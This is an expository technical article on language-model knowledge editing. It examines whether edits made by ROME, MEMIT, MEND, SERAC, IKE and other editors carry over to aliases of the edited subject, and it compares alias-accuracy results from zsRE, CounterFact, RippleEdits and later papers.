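# Testing whether an edited fact in a language model holds for paraphrases and other names of its subject

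## What an edited fact is and what a test of it must show

Knowledge editing, or model editing, is the practice of changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Some of what a model learns from its training text is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date, as when a country gets a new prime minister. Retraining a large model to fix these errors is slow and expensive. In this literature, an editor is a method that instead alters some of the model's weights, attaches a memory to the model, or adds text to the prompt. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes editing from ordinary fine-tuning, which gives no precise control over what changes, and from retrieval, which gives the model whole passages, including any irrelevant material they contain.

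The same country, person or gene can have several names. After an edit changes a model's answer to a question that uses one name, the model may still give the old answer when the question uses another. Detecting this requires a separate test, because nearly all the questions researchers normally ask an edited model use the name that appeared in the edit.

A fact is usually written as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Slovenia, continent, Europe). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as inserting $(s, r, o^*)$ in place of $(s, r, o^c)$. For example, an edit could replace (Slovenia, continent, Europe) with (Slovenia, continent, Antarctica), where Europe is the old answer and Antarctica is the new answer. The name used in the edit, "Slovenia",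 is the original name, and "Republic of Slovenia" is an alias. The new fact is deliberately false, so if the model answers "Antarctica" after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

The triple is about a country, but the editor receives text containing the word "Slovenia", and a change made from that text is not guaranteed to hold when the country is called by another name.

### Kinds of editor

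Fine-tuning is the simplest editing method. It continues training on the single example until the model gives the new answer. Some variants train only one layer, which *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls FT-L in its tables. The similarly named FT+L of Meng and colleagues also caps how far any weight may move.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods. Meng and colleagues added noise to the tokens of a subject's name, which damaged the model's recall of the fact, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The feed-forward modules in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the name, so ROME rewrites the weights of one such module to make the model recall the new object when it processes the name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the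 change over several layers and can write many facts at once. The paper's comparisons include up to 10,000 edits on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

A trained editor is itself a neural network. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces one called MEND, which transforms the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a more targeted weight change. MEND learns this transformation beforehand from examples that pair each edit with a rephrasing whose answer should change and an unrelated question whose answer should not. The rephrasings in the training set therefore influence what a MEND edit generalizes to.

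T-Patcher adds neurons to the last feed-forward layer, roughly one for each mistake, without changing the existing weights. It trains each neuron to take effect only on the mistake it was added to correct.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which keeps edits in a memory outside the model. For each question, a scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant to it. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second model answers from the question and the corresponding edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

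In-context editing changes only the prompt. IKE puts the new fact before the question, along with worked demonstrations of when to use a new fact and when to disregard it. Yao and colleagues used 32 in their runs. ICE states the fact without demonstrations.

### The four standard scores

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) proposed early versions of the scores that most papers still report. These measured whether the model gave the edited answer, whether it also did so for equivalent questions, and whether its answers to other questions stayed the same. The scores are now called reliability, generalisation and locality. Yao and colleagues added a fourth, portability, for questions less directly related to the edit.

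Write $f_\theta$ for the unedited model, $f_{\theta_e}$ for the edited one, and $(x_e, y_e)$ for the edit question and its new answer. For any set $S$ of questions with required answers, let

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_{\theta_e}(y' \mid x) = y\}$$

which is the share of questions in $S$ where the edited model's most probable answer is the required one. The definitions of Yao and colleagues then come to

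$$\text{Reliability} = \mathrm{Acc}(\{(x_e, y_e)\})$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \mathrm{Acc}(N(x_e, y_e))$$

$$\text{Portability} = \mathrm{Acc}(P(x_e, y_e))$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim O(x_e, y_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

Here $N$ holds rephrasings of the edit question, $P$ holds questions that a model should answer differently if it has properly taken in the new fact, and $O$ holds questions that the edit should leave alone. For Slovenia:

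| Question to the edited model | Answer that passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which continent is Slovenia in? | Antarctica | Reliability |
| Slovenia belongs to what continent? | Antarctica | Generalisation |
| Which continent is Croatia in? | Whatever the unedited model answered | Locality |
| What is the highest mountain on Slovenia's continent? | Mount Vinson | Portability |
| Which continent is the Republic of Slovenia in? | Antarctica | Usually portability |

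An edit can score well on the wording it was trained on and poorly on paraphrases. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned only the first layer of a fact-checking model, every edit succeeded on the exact wording they had trained on, but only 42% of the edits carried over to paraphrases. An edit fails on locality when it changes answers it should have left alone. In one example from the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues corrected a model's answer for the president of Mexico, and the model then named the same man as vice president.

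Locality measures whether the edited model gives the same answers as it did before the edit, correct or not, so a wrong answer about Croatia that stays wrong still passes. For one dataset, Meng and colleagues instead report accuracy on unrelated questions. ROME scores 24.2% on that measure with GPT-2 XL, the same as the unedited model. Under the locality formula above, an edit that changed nothing else would score 100%.

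Reliability, generalisation and portability apply the same formula to different questions, so what a generalisation score measures depends on which questions are in $N$. The alias question could go in $N$, since it asks for the same fact as the edit, but Yao and colleagues put it in $P$. *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), lists their alias test under portability but lists the alias test from another benchmark, RippleEdits, under locality. Anyone comparing published results therefore has to check which questions were used for each score.

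### The datasets zsRE and CounterFact

Most published scores come from two datasets. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, zsRE, to train systems to extract facts from text. De Cao and colleagues adopted it for editing because part of it came with human-written paraphrases. Each record in the version Meng and colleagues used has a question ("What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?"), a rephrasing of it, and an unrelated question.

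Meng and colleagues built CounterFact as a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a false answer to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true one. Using false answers matters because the zsRE edit questions require true ones, and GPT-2 XL already scored 22% on them before any editing. A CounterFact record normally includes two paraphrases, along with prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the old answer. For example, one record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow and includes a prompt to test, among other things, whether the model still places the Turkish Red Crescent in Ankara.

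Those neighbours are control questions, which resemble the test question but whose answers should not change. They are a much harder test than random questions. On GPT-J, Yao and colleagues measured a locality of 96% for T-Patcher on zsRE and 8% on CounterFact. Both datasets are still used. *MetaKE* (2026), which presents a newer editor, uses zsRE to test paraphrases and locality, and CounterFact to test replacing true facts with false ones.

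### Why good paraphrase scores left a gap

Some editors score very well on these measures. For ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, Yao and colleagues report 99% reliability, 95% generalisation and 99% locality. Because of where the paraphrases came from, these figures can't show that the model has a new belief about the subject that holds whatever the subject is called.

Levy and colleagues hired crowd workers to write question templates. The workers saw example sentences with X in place of the entity and wrote questions about X, such as "Where did x graduate from?" or "What is x's alma mater?" The instructions encouraged them to vary the wording, but they could vary only the wording of the relation. The dataset then inserts an entity's name into each template, so the different questions about one person all use the same name. Human paraphrases covered only 30% of the zsRE data, and De Cao and colleagues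 produced more by machine translation into German and back, which is unlikely to replace a proper name. For example, the rephrased Panzer question in CounterFact's sister set is a clumsier sentence about a launch date that still contains "Panzer 58".

CounterFact keeps to the subject's name even more strictly. Each template is written for a relation, such as "The headquarters of {} is in", and a program inserts the subject's name into the gap. None of its 42,876 paraphrase prompts uses another name for the subject. Even the stock example of a successful generalisation in the MEND paper, from "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to "Who is the UK PM?", abbreviates the office but keeps "UK".

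The Slovenia edit may have changed the model's answers about the country, or only what the model produces after the word "Slovenia". Both accounts predict "Antarctica" for every paraphrase in zsRE or CounterFact, so adding more paraphrases can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the prompt uses another name for the country. The second account is plausible because ROME targets the last token of the subject's name.

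Yao and colleagues noticed that most rephrasings keep the subject's name and reword the relation, and they added subject-replacement questions, which replace the name with an alias. For example, a question about the gene PRDM16 becomes one about "PR domain containing 16", and table tennis becomes "ping pang". A natural way to summarize such a test is alias accuracy, the share of these questions to which the edited model gives the new answer.

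### What a pass on an alias shows

Suppose the edited model places the Republic of Slovenia in Antarctica. If a few other conditions hold, this is evidence that the edit applies to the country and not just to the name used in the edit.

A test must show that the model doesn't give the new answer to every question. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on CounterFact, reliability was 99.9% and generalisation 97.5%, but locality was only 1%. An edit like that would probably pass most alias tests, but this wouldn't show that the model had tied the new fact to its subject, because it would also have placed Croatia in Antarctica. Alias accuracy should therefore be reported with a locality score, preferably one measured on close neighbours of the subject.

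The alias must also be one the model could use before the edit. If the unedited model already places the Republic of Slovenia in Europe, the name is a known alias, and a failure after the edit is evidence about the edit. Otherwise, the model may fail only because it never connected the name with the country.

Some aliases are easier tests than others. "Republic of Slovenia" ends with the original name, so an edit tied to the word "Slovenia" might still work there. "Ping pang" shares no words with "table tennis", so passing on it is better evidence that the edit isn't tied to the original wording.

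Passing these tests does not show whether the consequences of the fact have changed. The alias question tests the same edited triple, and the only other thing the model needs to know is that the two names belong to one country. To name the highest mountain on Slovenia's continent, the model must combine the edit with a second fact, about Antarctica. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues count both rephrasings and entailed facts as within the scope of an edit, but they treat entailed facts as harder because the answers differ from the edit's own. In their example, the edit makes Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister, and the test question is where he is prime minister.

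An edit can hold under other names for its subject without changing the facts that follow from it. Meng and colleagues say that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. They explain that the model stores the Space Needle as Seattle's landmark separately from Seattle's landmark as the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. A model edited to place Slovenia in Antarctica could therefore answer "Antarctica" under every name for Slovenia and still place Ljubljana in Europe. This is a reason to report alias accuracy separately, as Yao and colleagues do, alongside results for reversed questions and one-step reasoning. If the three were averaged into a single portability score, good results on the other two could hide a serious failure on aliases, or the other way round.

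## Two published alias tests and why their scores disagree

In 2023, two research groups tested whether edits carry over to aliases and got almost opposite results. Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME and got the new answer on 37% of questions that used an alias. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used the same editor on the same model and got at least 90%. (Their paper was a preprint in 2023 and came out in a journal the following year.)

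Yao and colleagues concluded that ROME, MEMIT, MEND and SERAC adapt to one expression for the subject, not to the concept it refers to. Cohen and colleagues also criticized current editors, but found that alias questions were the only kind on which every editor they tested did well throughout their benchmark.

### Subject replacement in zsRE and CounterFact

Yao and colleagues took names for their subject-replacement questions from the "Also known as" field in Wikidata, the public database of entities and facts that accompanies Wikipedia. If they didn't find the subject there, they asked GPT-4 for a synonym. This gave them 293 questions for zsRE and 213 for CounterFact. They report a single alias score per editor, which counts names from both sources equally, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the GPT-4 names were harder.

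It's also unclear which dataset the scores describe. The paper presents the new questions as an addition to zsRE, but it counts CounterFact questions as well, and its table of alias scores doesn't name a dataset. Either set of paraphrase scores could therefore be the right comparison. These are the percentages for GPT-J, ordered by alias accuracy:

| Editor | Alias accuracy | Paraphrases, zsRE | Paraphrases, CounterFact | Locality, CounterFact |
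|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Patcher | 96.65 | 94.95 | 83.98 | 8.37 |
| IKE | 88.77 | 99.87 | 72.67 | 35.57 |
| FT-L | 72.96 | 49.20 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| MEND | 42.45 | 97.66 | 74.20 | 93.75 |
| ROME | 37.42 | 94.90 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| MEMIT | 27.73 | 87.16 | 73.13 | 97.17 |
| SERAC | 17.79 | 89.96 | 99.41 | 98.89 |

For the bottom four editors, the drop from paraphrases to aliases is large whichever dataset is the right comparison. The smallest drop is MEND's, whose alias score is 32 points below its score on CounterFact paraphrases, and the largest is SERAC's, at 82 points. Sampling error can't explain these drops, since with 293 questions it would move ROME's score by only five or six points either way. A larger model didn't help much either. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, ROME scored 44.57% on aliases and MEMIT scored 30.98%.

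The top three alias scores may partly reflect leakage, where the edited model gives the new answer for other subjects in general. Yao and colleagues describe all three editors as performing very well with a substituted subject, but they also have the worst locality on CounterFact. The four editors that did badly on aliases all have locality above 93%.

FT-L, with a locality of 1%, is the clearest case. Its alias score is odd for another reason. FT-L produced the new answer on only 55% of the zsRE edit questions, so if the alias questions also came from zsRE, the model did better on names that were not in the edit than on the edit questions.

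IKE's score is more credible. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues asked about other attributes of the edited subject. For example, after changing Grant Hill's profession, they asked which country he represents in sport. IKE left 84% of those answers as they should be and T-Patcher 92%, compared with 13% for FT-L. So neither IKE nor T-Patcher attaches the new answer to every question about the subject. Still, because T-Patcher scored 8% on neighbours, it is unclear how many of its alias passes are leakage.

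### Three published examples

The paper prints three of its subject-replacement questions, and only the one about the gene PRDM16 changes the subject's name and nothing else.

In the second example, the original question is when the Liu Song dynasty was abolished. The alias version is about when "the Former Song" ended, so it changes the wording as well as the name. "Former Song" is a real name for this dynasty, but it's easy to confuse with the much better known Song dynasty, founded in 960. A model that gave a date for the wrong dynasty would fail this question, but the failure would show little about the edit.

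The third example turns "Table tennis was formulated in" into "ping pang, that originated in". This again changes the wording, and the result isn't quite a sentence. The name is also doubtful, because English speakers write "ping-pong" and "ping pang" is a romanization of the Chinese word. It may appear very rarely as a name for the sport in GPT-J's English training text.

The three examples show that the test doesn't always change only the name, and that a failure could have at least three causes: the edit didn't carry over to the alias, the model hadn't linked the alias to the subject before the edit, or the other changes to the sentence affected the answer. They are too few to show how common these problems are among the 506 questions. For their one-step reasoning questions, Yao and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by keeping only linked facts that the unedited model could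 supply, meaning that the answer was among its ten most probable predictions. They describe no such check for aliases.

### Subject aliasing in RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues study what they call ripple effects, the other facts that should change or stay the same after an edit. Subject aliasing is one of six criteria in their benchmark, RippleEdits. In their running example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and for the alias question the model must name the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.

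The benchmark has three subsets, which differ in where the facts come from:

- Recent contains 2,000 facts that Wikidata contributors changed within a period of 250 days after July 2022. These are real updates, which a model trained earlier would lack.
- Random contains 1,000 false facts. Cohen and colleagues sorted Wikidata entities into ten groups by the number of facts recorded about them and sampled from every group, so many of the subjects are obscure.
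- Popular contains 1,000 false facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022.

The object of each false fact came from another fact with the same relation, so the capital of France could become London, for example, but not a person or a date.

Cohen and colleagues wrote one question template for each of 54 relations, with a gap for the subject, such as "The date of birth of <e> is". For the alias questions, they filled the gap with each of the subject's Wikidata aliases, so only the name changes. This is the design's main advantage over that of Yao and colleagues. An edit has on average 1.8 alias questions in Recent, 1.3 in Random and 4.7 in Popular.

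Cohen and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen test questions by hand. All 200 made sense, and 98.5% were grammatical. The exceptions contained names in languages other than English. These results are much stronger evidence for the quality of the templates than for the quality of the aliases. The averages above imply that about 9,600 of the 98,000 questions use aliases, so a random sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them. A question also counted as making sense if its subject, relation and object were of types that fit together. This check would reject "The capital of Hilary Clinton is" but accept a question that used the wrong person's name.

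Before computing scores, Cohen and colleagues filtered out every edit that failed on its own question and every test question that the model had answered incorrectly before the edit. For alias questions, the second filter should leave only aliases the model already knew. With GPT-J, about a third of the test questions in Recent and Random remained after both filters, as did 76% of those in Popular. These shares cover all six criteria, and the paper doesn't give them for aliases alone.

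The model then generated up to 20 tokens for each remaining question. An answer passed if any known name of the new object appeared in the text. Cohen and colleagues averaged the results over each edit's questions and then over all edits, so an edit doesn't count more because its subject has more aliases.

They tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND and ICE, though not on every model. Their version of ICE puts the words "Imagine that" before the new fact. The lowest alias score was 86.8%, for ROME on GPT-2 XL in Recent. ICE scored 100% in every setting. In Popular, every other combination of method and model also scored 100%, except ROME on GPT-J, which scored 98.6%.

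These editors did not do well on other criteria. In Popular, ROME on GPT-J correctly answered only 5.5% of the questions about logical consequences of the edit. It also got only 22.3% right on questions about facts the edit should not have changed, although the unedited model had answered all of those correctly.

Three combinations of editor and model appear in both papers, so their alias scores can be compared directly:

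| Editor and model | Yao and colleagues | RippleEdits, Recent | RippleEdits, Random | RippleEdits, Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 37.4 | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 27.7 | 88.4 | 95.6 | 100 |
| ROME, GPT-NeoX | 44.6 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |

Even the smallest difference in this table is more than 50 points.

### What could cause the gap

The two tests differ in almost every part of their design:

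| | Yao and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Wikidata, or GPT-4 for subjects not found there | Wikidata only, using every alias |
| Wording around the name | Also changed in two of three printed examples | Fixed template for each relation |
| Subjects | Those of zsRE and CounterFact | Recent, random and popular Wikidata subjects |
| Alias questions | 506 | About 9,600 before filtering |
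| Edits that count | No filter described | Only edits that succeeded on their own question |
| Questions that count | No filter described | Only those the unedited model answered correctly |
| What passes | The most probable answer is the new answer | Any name of the new object within 20 tokens |

The difference in how the tests treat failed edits can't explain much of the gap for GPT-J. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT both succeeded on more than 99% of the edit questions, so dropping failed edits would hardly have changed their alias scores.

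Rewording by itself also looks like a minor cause. ROME passed 95% of zsRE paraphrases and 87% of those in CounterFact. If rewording and renaming caused failures independently, removing the rewording would raise ROME's alias score from 37% to between 39% and 43%. But they may not be independent. A model might answer correctly when only the name is odd or only the sentence is clumsy, yet fail when the prompt has both problems, as in "ping pang, that originated in".

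The subjects' fame probably matters somewhat. For ROME on GPT-J, the alias score rises from 90% in Recent to 99% in Popular. This difference is small compared with the gap between the papers, although the filters may have narrowed it by removing obscure subjects' aliases that the model didn't know.

The filter for known aliases could in principle account for nearly all of the gap. Suppose only 40% of the aliases that Yao and colleagues used would have passed this filter with GPT-J, and that ROME succeeded on 94% of those, as it did in Random, and on none of the others. ROME's score would then be about 37%, which is what they found. A 40% pass rate is plausible, given how few questions remained after filtering in Recent and Random.

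IKE and T-Patcher could score far above 40% on the same questions even if GPT-J doesn't know most of the aliases. IKE puts the new answer in the prompt, so the model can copy it even for a name it has never seen. T-Patcher's poor locality suggests that its new answers spread to other subjects, so it could also give the new answer for an alias the model doesn't know.

Different scoring methods may also explain the disagreement, since searching 20 tokens for any name of the object is more lenient than comparing with one expected answer. It's unclear how Yao and colleagues computed their scores. ROME's 37.42% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 293, 213 or 506 questions, so they probably gave partial credit for answers with some of the tokens right, although their formula doesn't include partial credit.

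The published scores can't separate these explanations because the factors behind them all differ between the two papers. Neither paper breaks down its alias scores by the source of the alias or by whether the model knew it. Rescoring Yao and colleagues' questions with only the aliases the model knew would test the most promising explanation.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on editing methods report alias scores, mostly using questions from the Popular subset of RippleEdits. These papers use roughly the same source of names and templates, so they help narrow down the causes of the gap. A newer benchmark, *UniEdit* (2025), has its own alias criterion.

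*SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editor of the same name, follows the original protocol and reports results on 100 single edits. The new editor scored 100% on aliases, as did AlphaEdit, a locate-and-edit method that restricts its weight changes to avoid disturbing a stored set of other knowledge. MEMIT scored 13.1% on aliases and 7.4% on preservation, which tests whether the model still gives other correct answers that the edit should have left in place, such as the sister Prince already had. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, MEMIT scored 100% on both criteria in Popular. The low alias score in *SUIT* is therefore more likely to reflect damage to the model, or unsuitable settings for MEMIT, than a specific difficulty with names.

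*MetaKE* also follows the official protocol, testing LLaMA3-8B on the full Popular subset. Its editor tied with AlphaEdit on aliases and improved on it in the other five criteria. If AlphaEdit already scored 100% on aliases, as it did in *SUIT*, no improvement was possible there.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report 100% alias accuracy in all six of their conditions. They adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and ran ordinary models for comparison. Each condition began with 100 edits, but they computed alias accuracy only over edits that had succeeded on their own question. For MEMIT, that was 99 edits on Qwen2.5, 44 on LLaMA-3 and 18 on LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. If failed edits had counted as alias failures, LLaDA's score would have been at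 most 18%. Park and Jo warn that each score describes a different subset of edits.

Two other papers use the same alias questions but count all the edits they attempted. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 single edits, which they chose so that enough of them had multi-step reasoning questions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied 839 edits one batch after another, ten requests at a time. Neither paper describes a filter for known aliases. Their scores are far lower than those in the original RippleEdits paper for the same editors and models:

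| Model | Source | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Cohen and colleagues | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | Cao and colleagues | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-J | Cohen and colleagues | 98.6 | 100 |
| GPT-J | Huang and colleagues | 62.9 | 57.1 |

In the GPT-J comparison, Huang and colleagues left earlier edits in place while adding later ones, and they had every editor change a set of related facts along with each requested edit. An alias question could therefore fail because the edit was tied to the original name or because another edit had interfered with it. ROME's reliability in this experiment was 96.8%, so interference can't have been too severe for the original names. That score is surprising, because Yao and colleagues found that ROME had already deteriorated after 100 successive edits.

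With those caveats, aliases were a weak point for every editor in the experiment. On GPT-J, LLaMA3-8B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the existing editors scored between 53% and 69% on aliases, with reliability above 93%. AlphaEdit, which scored 100% in *SUIT*, scored about 62% on all three models. JNO, the editor that Huang and colleagues propose, scored highest, between 73% and 77%. It plans the requested edit and the related changes together.

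Cao and colleagues also tested two editors that leave the model's weights unchanged and shift its internal activations when a prompt seems to concern the edit. One is their own, MEGA. The other comes from *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated it on the alias questions of 885 Popular edits. On GPT-2 XL, SAKE scored 70% on aliases and MEGA 64%, compared with 53% for ROME. But Cao and colleagues fitted MEGA to 100 paraphrases of each edit and ten prompts about its implications, whereas ROME learns from the edit itself. On LLaMA2-7B, ROME (73%) and MEMIT (79%) scored higher than both SAKE and MEGA.

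Their alias scores for IKE, 1% with GPT-2 XL and 5% with LLaMA2-7B, are hard to believe. IKE succeeded on more than 90% of the edits, and in the earlier tests, editors that put the new fact in the prompt, as IKE does, were among the best on aliases. IKE's demonstrations include examples in which the model should ignore the new fact, so a model might treat an alias as a different subject and ignore the fact there too. But Yao and colleagues used the same kinds of demonstrations and got 89%. The evaluation could also contain an error, since 1% is about what one would expect if the new fact had been missing from the prompt.

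The GPT-2 XL scores for ROME are the most directly comparable, because both groups made single edits and drew on the same set of names, templates and famous subjects. Those shared features can't explain why Cohen and colleagues found 100% and Cao and colleagues found 53%. Failed edits explain very little of the gap, since ROME succeeded on 96% of the edits that Cao and colleagues tried. Aliases that the model didn't know probably explain more. With GPT-2 XL, 71% of the Popular test questions survived the filters that Cohen and colleagues applied. If the alias questions survived at the same rate, and ROME would have failed all the discarded ones, its unfiltered score on their test would still have been about 71%. The remaining difference could come from how each group scored the answers, from its editing software, or from how Cao and colleagues chose their 120 edits.

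## Why an edit can work for one name and fail for another

ROME changes a model's weights by a simple formula, which shows that how much of the change reaches an alias depends on how closely the model's internal representation of the alias resembles that of the original name. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this resemblance in *Keys to Robust Edits* and found that it was usually low. Editors that rely on a memory or on the prompt can fail on the same alias for other reasons.

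### How ROME writes a fact

Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward module with two weight matrices. The first turns the current token's internal state into a longer vector. The second, $W$, turns that vector into an output, which the model adds to the token's state. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which the longer vector is a key $k$ and the output is a value $v = Wk$. On this view, the key for "Slovenia" produces a value from which later layers can extract "Europe".

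ROME first computes a key for the subject. It runs the model on 50 random texts, each two to ten tokens long and followed by the subject's name, and records the key at the name's last token. If $s$ is the name and $x_j$ a random text, the average is

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Averaging reduces the influence of whatever comes before the name, but all the texts end with the same name.

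Next, ROME uses gradient descent to find a value vector $v_*$ for the new answer. When $v_*$ replaces the module's output at the last token of "Slovenia", the model continues the edit prompt with "Antarctica". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Slovenia is a", so that the model still treats Slovenia as a country. ROME has not changed any weights yet.

Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that $k_*$ brings out $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other memories as possible. Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the keys and values already stored. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ minimizes $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Write $C = KK^\top$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. If $W$ was already the best fit to the stored pairs, then $WC = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives $\hat{W}C = VK^\top + \Lambda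 k_*^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\, k_*^\top C^{-1}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where the requirement $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$.

Taking the key from the subject's name helps ROME handle paraphrases. When Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) took it from the last token of the whole question instead, in *Everything Is Editable*, ROME's accuracy fell from 78% to 44% on the edit questions and from 68% to 24% on paraphrases. Rewording a question often changes how it ends but leaves the name, and so most of the key, the same. The drawback is that the edit depends on the name.

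MEMIT also takes its keys from the subject's name, and one of its failures suggests that these keys contain little else. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that when MEMIT writes several facts about different subjects in one batch, batch size has almost no effect on success. If the facts all share one subject, success drops sharply with only two facts and falls below 50% with ten. This makes sense if all the facts about a subject have nearly the same key, because the memory would then have to return several different values for that key.

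### How much of the edit reaches an alias

Let $k_s$ be the key at the last token of an alias. Multiplying it by the new matrix gives

$$\hat{W}k_s = Wk_s + \beta_s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta_s = \frac{k_s^\top C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The first term is the value the alias produced before the edit. The second is the correction ROME made for the original name, multiplied by $\beta_s$. For the key $k_*$, $\beta_s$ is 1. An alias with a $\beta_s$ of 0.3 receives 30% of the correction. The old value remains in every case, so the scaled correction must outweigh it for the edit to work.

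This fraction is the whitened similarity of the two keys, scaled so that the original name scores 1. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which keys of all kinds tend to be large. As an illustration, suppose that keys had only two components, that $C$ were diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and that the original name had the key (10, 1). An alias with the key (10, −1) would look nearly identical by ordinary cosine similarity, at 0.98. But almost every key has a large first component, so sharing it means little. The whitened similarity is

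$$\beta_s = \frac{10\cdot 10/100 - 1\cdot 1}{10\cdot 10/100 + 1\cdot 1} = 0$$

and the alias would receive none of the edit. Ordinary cosine similarity can therefore be a poor guide to which aliases ROME will reach.

Whether a given fraction of the correction is enough depends on how strongly the model favours the old answer. Suppose the old answer leads the new one by 2 logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. Suppose also that the full correction adds 8 logits in favour of the new answer, and that a partial correction adds proportionally less.

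| Name | $\beta_s$ | Added for the new answer | New answer's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | 1.00 | 8.0 | +6.0 |
| First alias | 0.35 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Second alias | 0.20 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

The break-even point is 2/8, or 0.25. The two aliases receive similar amounts of the edit, yet a test that checks only the top answer would count one as a success and the other as a failure.

The formula for $\beta_s$ is exact for the edited layer, but the step from that layer's output to logits is simplified. The later layers aren't linear, and the old answer's lead over the new one can differ between names. If Europe has a smaller lead for "the Republic of Slovenia" than for "Slovenia", the alias needs a smaller share of the correction.

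### Measured similarities and scores

Yan and colleagues measured whitened similarity in Llama-2-7B for 100 facts from CounterFact. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate ten other names for each subject. For comparison, they also tested the original name with its tokens shuffled and, separately, with 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt. They normalized the similarities so that the original name scored 1, which makes them comparable with $\beta_s$.

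For the generated names, similarity was generally below 0.4 and sometimes no higher than for randomly chosen keys. Shuffling the original name had a similar effect. Adding unrelated text lowered similarity less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

They then made single edits on 400 other facts and tested the edited models on the same kinds of questions. These are the percentages for CounterFact:

| Model | Editor | Edit question | Paraphrases | Generated names |
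|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 99.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 99.7 | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 99.6 | 69.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 75.6 | 75.9 |

ROME's 61% on Llama-2 falls between the 37% that Yao and colleagues found on GPT-J and the 90% or more in RippleEdits. ROME did worse on zsRE, scoring between 44% and 54% on generated names across the three models.

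The paraphrase column shows that changing the wording reduced the edits' success about as much as changing the name did, and more for MEMIT on Mistral. Edits often failed under other names in these results, but that doesn't mean names are harder than paraphrases. Yao and colleagues found a much larger difference between the two.

ROME succeeded on 61% of the generated names even though most similarities were below 0.4. The logit example suggests how this is possible, since 0.4 is well above the break-even point there. Yan and colleagues also found that ROME's edited values were much larger than the values they replaced, so a modest fraction of the correction could still be enough.

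Some failures may come from aliases the model didn't know. Yan and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right under the original name, but they don't describe a similar check for the generated names. An unknown alias would probably have low similarity too, so the similarity measurements can't rule out this explanation.

### Moving the keys closer together

Yan and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by adding a small adapter, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), between the key and the edited matrix. Its projection learns to move the keys of a subject's other names towards $k_*$, and its gate determines for each token whether to apply that movement. A second training objective keeps $k_*$ itself from drifting.

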